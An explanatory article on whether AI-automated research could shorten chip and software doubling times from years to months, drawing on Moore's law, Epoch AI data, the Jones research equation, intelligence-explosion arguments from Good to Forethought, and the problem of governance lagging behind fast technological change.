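# Could AI Research Cut Chip Doubling Times from Two Years to Months, and Could Governance Keep Up?

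## What is doubling, how fast, and what governance lag means

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pattern has roughly held for half a century, and it helped make computing cheap enough to train today's AI systems. So far, people have done most of the research behind it. If AI systems took over that research, better chips could run more AI researchers, which could design the next chips sooner, and the doubling time might shrink to months. Some researchers expect that software would improve much faster while chips kept improving at their old pace. Others think physical and economic limits would hold back both. Faster doubling would leave governments less time to respond to each change. If a law took three years to write and apply, transistor counts would double once or twice in that time at the two-year pace, but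 twelve times if they doubled every three months.

Some of the disagreement comes from people not specifying what is doubling. It could be the work a chip does per second or per dollar, the number of chips factories produce, or the efficiency of software, which lets programmers get the same result from less computation. All of these have been growing, at very different rates, and Moore was writing only about the chip itself.

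### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in the magazine *Electronics* that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had been doubling about every year. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, up to the point where defects spoiled too many chips. He expected the doubling to continue at that rate for at least another decade, reaching about 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975, he judged that one source of the gains was running out and forecast that the doubling would slow to about every two years from around the end of the decade. The two-year rule comes from this later forecast, though people often attribute it to the 1965 article, as a piece on hardware and AI in the magazine Asterisk does.

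Neither forecast covered speed, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM linked to transistor size in a 1974 paper. If engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by k, and its voltage and current by k as well, it takes up 1/k² of the area and switches about k times as fast. It also draws 1/k² of the power, because power is voltage times current. A square millimetre of chip can therefore hold k² as many transistors without giving off more heat. With k at about 1.4, one generation of shrinking doubled the number of transistors in the same area and raised their speed by 40%, without increasing the chip's power use.

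This arrangement, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leak grows as the voltage needed to switch them falls, so designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. Running the chips any faster would have overheated them. According to Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, but the extra transistors had to work side by side, in more cores and in circuits specialised for one kind of task. Most programs gained little from this, but neural networks gained a great deal because training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which splits easily into parallel parts.

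Transistor cost, Moore's original criterion, has improved less than transistor count. According to the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. These figures come from one firm, and better design can still lower the cost of a computation even if transistors don't get cheaper. Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. According to Asterisk, peak operations per second grew 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the rate at which the main kind of memory could supply data to the processor grew 30-fold. On those numbers, peak operations per second doubled every 1.2 years and the memory rate every four, so a training run that spends much of its time waiting for data gains less from a new chip than the chip's specification suggests.

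### Measured doubling times

Researchers usually report growth as a yearly factor g, and the doubling time follows from it:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.3 a year doubles every 0.693/0.262 = 2.6 years. One that grows by a factor of 16 a year doubles four times a year, or every three months. At the slow end of the range, small differences in the annual growth factor g change the doubling time a lot. Raising g from 1.36 to 1.49 shortens it by more than half a year.

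*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, by Rahman, has the longest record here of the raw speed of AI chips, measured in peak operations on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI work. Narrower samples give faster rates. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a study by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson that covered only Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years. Energy efficiency has improved about as fast as speed, according to Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

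Most of the recent figures come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose running summary, *Trends in AI* (2026), is dated 5 November. Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That interval corresponds to doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years, a range that includes the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The estimate is based on twelve quarters of data and, in effect, one change of chip generation. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

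The stock of computing power depends on both how many chips exist and how good each one is. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, by dividing the total peak 8-bit operations of every chip sold by those of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives the latest yearly change in the stock.

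Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a given capability, is the hardest of these to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
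|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (mostly density) | 1.4× | about 2 years | since the 1970s | Asterisk |
| AI chip performance, 16-bit | 1.36× | 2.3 years | long record to 2024 | Rahman |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 1.6× | 1.4 years | long record to 2026 | Heffernan |
| Price-performance of AI chips sold | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4× | 2.1 years | long record to 2024 | Rahman |
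| Total stock of AI computing power | 3.3× | 7 months | 2022 to January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| The same stock, latest year | 2.6× | 9 months | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 2.8× | 8 months | 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues |

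Every measure of the chip itself doubles every 1.4 to 2.3 years. The doublings that take months all involve the number of chips or the software.

Peak operations leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is serving many users at once. Epoch's new index for this kind of work includes both, and it shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6 times for peak operations. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Blackwell-generation GB300 does the work of eight older H200s on the same index, so a single generation of chips can bring much more than a doubling on some tasks. The index is a calculation of potential, though, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch expects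 a gain of only about 2.2 times from the next generation.

### Why AI computing doubles in months

Higher spending explains most of the gap. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in AI chip purchases in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, a fivefold rise after inflation. Over the same two years, the performance a dollar could buy grew about 2.3-fold. The computing power sold each year therefore rose nearly twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors are added rather than multiplied, spending accounts for about two-thirds of that increase.

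Growth in the computation used for training runs depends even more on spending. According to Epoch AI, that computation grows by a factor of 5 a year and its cost by a factor of 3.5. Computation per dollar therefore grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is roughly the rate at which chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, covers a longer period and also traces growth, by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, primarily to bigger machines. The largest now hold more than 100,000 chips.

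In 2025, however, better chips contributed slightly more than higher spending, because performance per dollar rose 1.9 times and spending 1.6 times. Counting chips can also understate what buyers are paying for, because each chip has become more expensive. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, and has roughly 200 times the performance.

The distinction matters for forecasts because a budget cannot grow fivefold every two years for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending on AI is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock's growth must approach it too, because old chips will make up an ever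 smaller share of the total. The drop from 3.3 to 2.6 in the table looks like the start of this.

Researchers use the term effective compute for the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and doubles about every three months. Across the full range of the algorithmic estimate, the doubling time is between two and a half and four months. The inputs to frontier AI therefore already double in months, even with chips improving at close to the old pace of Moore's law.

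Prices give a rough check on estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or halves every four to five months. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, and some may come from sellers cutting their margins, so better algorithms don't account for all of it.

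### The research equation

Whether AI research would shorten the doublings of the chip itself is a question about how research effort turns into progress. Economists have a standard way to write this down, often called the Jones model after Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, for example the computations per second that a dollar buys, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. E is research effort by people or AI systems. The formula leaves out a constant that only sets the units.

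The exponent λ is the gain from adding researchers. Doubling E multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, and λ is usually below 1, because two teams will often chase the same idea. The exponent β stands for rising difficulty. Dividing both sides by A makes its role easier to see:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. Steady growth therefore takes more and more research effort, which is consistent with Moore's law having required a growing number of researchers.

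The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. For example, r is 1 if doubling the input doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that existing estimates for AI software rest on flawed data, so its r is still in dispute.

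Now let AI systems do all the research, and suppose that the effort they supply grows in proportion to the technology, because twice the computing power per dollar runs twice as many of them. Put E = cA, with c a constant, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1) and stay the same length if the two are equal. If β is larger, doublings get longer, even with all the research automated.

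How quickly doubling times shorten depends on the difference between the exponents, λ−β, and not on r alone. As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes 24 months. If the gap is 1, the next doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the three-month pace arrives after three and a half years. If the gap is 0.3, each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, and reaching the same pace takes ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) and a little over nine years. Both cases could have an r of 2, with λ and β equal to 2 and 1 in the first and 0.6 and 0.3 in the second, although a λ of 2 would be strange because it would mean researchers never get in each other's way.

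In the accelerating case, the equation makes doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, though physical limits would intervene first. The assumption that E keeps pace with A is more questionable. A better algorithm can run immediately on existing chips, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could outpace diminishing returns for software. A better chip design adds nothing to research effort until someone has manufactured and installed the chip, and the equation has no term for that delay. It also leaves out the jump in E when AI takes over from people. That jump could sharply cut the current doubling time even with r below 1, but the doublings would then lengthen again.

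### Governance lag

Governance lag is the time between a change in the technology and an institution's effective response to it. In that time, the institution has to notice the change, decide what to do, and enforce the decision.

Noticing a change can already take months. Epoch's series on chip price-performance came out in August 2026 but stops at the end of 2025, because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. A regulator who relied on it would have seen the market as it was eight months earlier, and the computing power sold each quarter doubles in nearly that time. Deciding includes drafting, consultation, negotiation and votes. Enforcing starts when the rule applies and includes hiring inspectors, the first audits and, often, the first court cases. These stages can overlap, and speeding up one may do little if the delay is in another. Better monitoring, for example, does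 not help much if a legislature needs four years to pass a bill.

This worry predates modern AI. David Collingridge described one form of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the economy depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the main problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Gary Marchant and colleagues described a "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). They argued that technologies were developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to adapt, and that many laws assumed the technology they covered would not change.

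Collingridge's dilemma arises because technologies become hard to change before their effects are well understood, which can happen even when a technology develops slowly, as the motor car did. The pacing problem depends on how fast technology changes relative to institutions, so it gets worse as the doubling time shrinks unless institutions speed up as well. If each doubling takes T years, a lag of L years contains L/T doublings. T has to be the doubling time of whatever the rule is meant to control, and it is much longer for chip design than for the total computation behind an AI model.

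## The case that chip doublings would shrink to months

AI systems doing the work of chip engineers would think faster with each generation of chips, because they would run on the chips they were improving. Human engineers get faster computers but don't think any faster. If chips twice as fast let the AI systems do two years of research in one, the next doubling would take a year, the one after it six months, and so on. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Early versions left out the time it takes to make a chip, but a version from 2025 includes it.

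### From Good to the speed explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the general argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published the same year as Moore's article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument is about ability, though, and does not establish whether each new machine would take a month or a decade.

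A rate came twenty years later, when the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tied the cost of computing to the number of people working on it. That cost had been halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, so if AI systems doubled that community, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more AI researchers, who would cut the cost faster still. He wrote this as two equations:

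dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that at R = 1 a year's spending buys the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. A is 0.173, the value at which a community of constant size doubles x every four years. Combining the two gives

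dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, it reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff put that time at 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in the budget lengthens it less than fivefold. If computing power per dollar starts out doubling every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI's recent figures suggest, the time for R = 0.1 falls from 11.1 years to about six.

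His own example used R = 0.1, with someone spending $10 million a year when 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, cost $100 million, which he expected around 2025. In his equations, the cost halves every 4/c years. The halving time falls from four years to two in a little over five years, then to three months in about five more, and the rest of the speedup happens in the last nine months. Nearly half the period would therefore pass before computing improved twice as fast as at the start.

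Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, noting that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut costs by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

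Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list. He imagined faster researchers, rather than more of them as Solomonoff had. The essay's opening, as Papworth reposted it in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, then changes this to every two years of work, and then to every two *subjective* years of work. A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year, however long that takes by the clock. Once AI systems match people and run on the latest chips, two subjective years take less clock time with every doubling.

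Yudkowsky also estimated that this would begin in 2021, based on the computing speeds of the time, their doubling time and a guess at the processing power of the human brain. According to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its date and its argument from hardware trends. The missed date counts against the idea that computing power alone is enough to match human researchers, but it is weak evidence about how fast chips would improve after AI systems had matched those researchers.

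The philosopher David Chalmers called this argument the speed explosion and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion. Machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse, so either explosion could happen alone. He also considered them together. Suppose a machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. Infinitely many generations would then follow within four years. Chalmers accepted that physics would stop this at some point, but he doubted that human brains were anywhere near the limit.

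He was more cautious about the part that depends on intelligence. A 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, the machines would end up only about 21% more intelligent, however many generations followed. Chip gains could level off in a similar way if each doubling makes the next one harder.

### The four-year series

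In Yudkowsky's version, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, then 1.5, and so on. After n of them, the time that has passed is

48 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months

The term in brackets approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the whole series of doublings fits into four years. Chips are 8 times as fast after three and a half years and 16 times as fast three months later. Four years is the slower estimate because it assumes that AI researchers don't benefit from better chips until a full doubling is complete. If every small improvement sped up their work immediately, the first doubling would take about 17 months and the series would end after about 35.

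Computers have helped to design computers for decades, and the doubling time has not collapsed. People who defend the series reply that the feedback has been weak because the researchers were human. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, asks how much Intel's engineers would slow down with only 1998 computers, and how much they would speed up with 2018 computers. He said he couldn't answer, but he thought it would be "way off base" to expect the old machines to throw progress back to its 1998 level. Old computers would delay the engineers' simulations but not their thinking. If the engineers were programs, old computers would slow everything they did.

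This reply explains why the past record doesn't refute the series. It isn't evidence that the series is right, which depends on several premises.

Chip doublings would shrink to months only if research alone set the pace. AI systems would have to do all of the research, since any task left to people would still take as long as it does now, and they would have to speed up without needing more money, electricity or laboratory equipment. Faster chips would also have to bring a proportional increase in research. But memory is lagging behind, so doubling a chip's peak speed may less than double the speed of an AI system running on it. Chips also now improve mostly by doing more work in parallel, so a better chip may be more useful for running two AI researchers at the old speed than one at twice the speed. With λ below 1, two researchers would achieve less than twice as much as one. In an afterthought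 to his article, Solomonoff argued instead that the parts of one large machine would share everything they knew in full detail, so a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science.

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that doublings don't get harder. Each takes the same two years of work, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the research equation. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' added speed would only offset the added work, and chips would go on doubling every 24 months. With a smaller increase, such as 1.5 times as much work each time, doubling times would still shrink, but more slowly.

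Finally, the argument requires that no step take a fixed amount of physical time. If manufacturing takes six months of every doubling and faster thinking cannot shorten it, the doubling time falls towards six months but no lower. The figures below, in months, combine this six-month manufacturing time with the assumption about difficulty. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Doubling | Yudkowsky's series | 1.5 times as much work each time | Six months of manufacturing each time | Both |
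|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 18 | 15 | 19.5 |
| 3rd | 6 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 16.1 |
| 4th | 3 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| 6th | 0.8 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 8th | 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Time for all eight | 4.0 years | 7.2 years | 7.0 years | 9.4 years |

With a fixed manufacturing time, the series no longer ends at a finite date, but the doublings in the last column still fall to about eight months. The claim that chip doublings would shrink to months therefore requires much less than the claim that they would shrink to nothing, and it can hold even if all these premises partly fail. To cut the doubling time from two years to three months, the whole cycle would have to run eight times as fast. If manufacturing alone took a year, though, the doubling time could never fall below that.

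### Three feedback loops

In the early arguments, AI researchers could use a better chip as soon as they had designed it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, gives each part of AI progress its own feedback loop and its own delay. In each loop, AI systems improve one input to AI, and the improved input produces better AI systems, which improve it further.

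| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Odds that the loop alone would sustain acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | about 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials | Building new fabs: years | about 80% |

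The chip-technology loop is the modern form of the speed explosion. It covers research at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. This research improves each chip without adding factories. The chip-production loop makes more chips, so it could cut the doubling time of the world's computing power to months even if each chip improved no faster than before.

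Forethought expects AI to take over software research first. All of that work happens on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves and study how their own staff do the job. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices without leaving a record for AI to learn from. Testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

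The loops would add to one another. Software alone might produce an intelligence explosion. If it didn't, software and chip technology together might, which Forethought calls an AI-technology intelligence explosion. A full-stack intelligence explosion would need all three loops. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three.

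### Where the odds come from

Forethought's companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), bases the odds of acceleration on r, the returns to research in the research equation. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The note draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

For chip technology, Forethought's note starts from a historical estimate that doubling all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment as well as people, doubled computing power per dollar about five times. Assuming that thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the note lowers r to about 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips can train more capable AI systems as well as run more of them. It lowers r to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and allows for a further, unspecified cut because experts think the current way of making chips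 is nearing its limits. That still leaves r "comfortably above 1".

If r were 4 and λ were 1, and research effort grew in proportion to chip performance, doublings would take 24, 14, 8.5, 5 and then 3 months. The three-month pace would arrive after a little over four years, with no allowance for manufacturing. But the estimate depends on two large adjustments, one raising it and the other lowering it, and the 60% is an assumption. If Forethought were confident in an r of 4, which is far above 1, the odds of acceleration should be well over 65%. The 65% figure seems to reflect doubt about whether a historical relationship between human research and chip prices would hold for AI systems working on harder problems.

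Software's r exceeds 1 by less. The note cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which fits about even odds of acceleration. For chip production, r should be at least about 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Better robots would push it higher. Scarce raw materials could pull it down, although innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past. Chip production therefore has the best odds of accelerating once robots do all the work, even though it would be the last to start.

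Forethought combines loops by adding their values of r, so two loops with an r of 0.6 each would accelerate together although neither could alone. It doesn't treat the software and chip-technology odds as independent, because the same problem could weaken both loops. If more intelligence added little to research, for example, every loop would be weaker. If they were independent, the combined odds would be well above 75%, because the chance that at least one loop was strong enough on its own would already be 82.5%.

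All of these odds are rough judgments that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Forethought says acceleration is less likely when those are included. The 65% is the chance that doublings would keep getting shorter once AI did all the research. It is not the chance that AI will take over chip research by a given date, or that doubling times will ever fall to months.

### How slow loops could speed up

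Forethought sketches three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. They describe the overall pace of AI progress, so none gives a doubling time for chips.

In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to produce acceleration even together, so progress accelerates only when robots are also building factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because the delays are long, and later becomes extremely fast. The bumpy scenario begins with a burst of software progress that fades after about three orders of magnitude. The hardware loops start slowly, then drive progress. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, much of it within months, and the resulting AI systems shorten the delays in the hardware loops before software reaches its limits. Chip technology then improves quickly from the start, with no lull between the software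 and hardware gains.

The rapid scenario gives the strongest reason to expect much shorter chip doublings, because better software could speed up research before chips improve. Suppose that better software lets companies do a thousand times as much AI research on the chips they already own, about the size of the burst in the bumpy scenario. Even with λ as low as 0.3, so that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, research progress would be eight times as fast. If chip progress kept pace, a two-year doubling would take three months. The research equation leaves out this one-off jump in effort, so the speedup could happen even with r below 1, though it might not last. This reasoning still assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments, and a factory would still have to make the chips.

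Forethought responds that researchers can also work on reducing factory delays. Companies would first use AI where it produces results soonest. As those gains ran out, they would have more and more reason to speed up the slower steps, for example by finding quicker ways to build a fab, and by then they would have much better AI systems.

Some chip improvements also avoid the longest delays. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, while a new ASML machine must first be built and installed. Basic materials research can take even longer to reach a product, but Forethought thinks chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress. If so, design alone could make chips improve faster for a while. New designs cannot replace better manufacturing forever, though, and Forethought estimates that the current kind of chip technology has room for only about two more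 orders of magnitude of improvement, or six or seven doublings.

Forethought's most extreme scenario is a theoretical limit on how fast AI progress could become, which it does not forecast. It assumes effective compute is growing tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes three years. If effective compute doubled every day, the same increase would take ten days, and progress would be about a hundred times as fast. For software, Forethought points out that developers could deploy and test some improvements within a day. For chip production, it cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days, although a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

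Forethought has no comparable example for chip technology and says it is hard to know whether the technology could double as quickly. But Forethought sees no obvious reason why it couldn't if factories could make chips in a day, instead of the months that printing them takes now.

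## The case that software would speed up while chips keep their pace

A company can run better software on the chips it already owns, and the improved AI system can start looking for the next improvement almost immediately. Software could therefore double in weeks while chips, which have to be manufactured, kept doubling about every two years.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems achieve years of AI progress in months or less through better algorithms, data and code alone. They expect chips to keep improving too, and think AI-driven hardware gains would make an explosion more likely.

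Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument eighteen months earlier in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Both also worked on the 2026 paper, so the two works are not independent. They asked what would happen if the amount of hardware stopped growing once AI could do all AI research.

Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. Suppose software took a month to double when full automation arrived, and r was 0.7. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five doublings would improve software roughly thirtyfold in under a year. With r at 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

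Such short doublings are conceivable because a company could run so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each AI researcher used that many tokens a day, the chips could run about 20 million of them (the uncertainty range is 2 million to 200 million). Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that it might at first need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

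### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues put numbers on the feedback with the research equation. A now stands for the quality of software, and research effort grows in proportion to it. They took λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated both for three areas of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by

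2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31

and each doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the one before. The number of doublings before progress is ten times as fast is

log₂ 10 / 0.39 ≈ 8.5

For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software alone doubles the efficiency of training. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

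After 17 months, software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency would be doubling roughly every two weeks. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. Chips that double every two years would have improved by about 60% in that time.

The tenfold pace arrives within 17 months largely because λ is 1.40, when it is usually below 1. With the same r of about 1.4 but a λ of 0.6, the gap between the exponents shrinks to 0.17, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years. With λ still at 1.40, it would take 31 months if the first doubling took eight months, as in the older estimate for language models. But the calculation leaves out the initial jump in research effort, which could make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months.

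### How well anyone knows r

The calculation also treats r as known. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1, so in the other two areas the data are compatible with progress slowing after full automation.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true value of r could differ from these estimates. Researchers made the past gains in software while computing power was growing fast, and some of the gains depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If hardware stayed fixed, r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. The figures also measure how efficiently companies train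 models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in each area by counting the people who had published papers in it, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

Correcting other omissions would raise r. Most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They may also undervalue gains in ability, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. The equation itself is also uncertain, because economists have checked it against fields that grew by a few per cent a year, far below the pace of an intelligence explosion.

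*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses the problem of the mediocre researchers by dividing software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

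Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold, which puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The returns for capability are higher, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and existing measurements of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments.

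### Three years of progress in one

Even if software speeds up AI progress, the acceleration could be modest. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates the size of the acceleration, again with fixed hardware. It gives about a 60% chance that software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%.

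A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with gains from both software and computing power. Forethought credits each with half, so to produce three years of progress in twelve months, software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual gains. Three years was the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

The simulation begins when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but according to Forethought's formula, progress becomes only about 15 times as fast. The extra copies speed it up by a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Their faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5. Forethought settled on a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the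 easiest improvements.

After this jump, r determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2. Forethought started with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then cut the estimate to 1.7 in two steps because the hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because easy discoveries run out. The distance to the limits of software is even more of a guess. Forethought puts it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, based on how much less computation a human brain seems to need for learning and how much better an algorithm might do than a brain.

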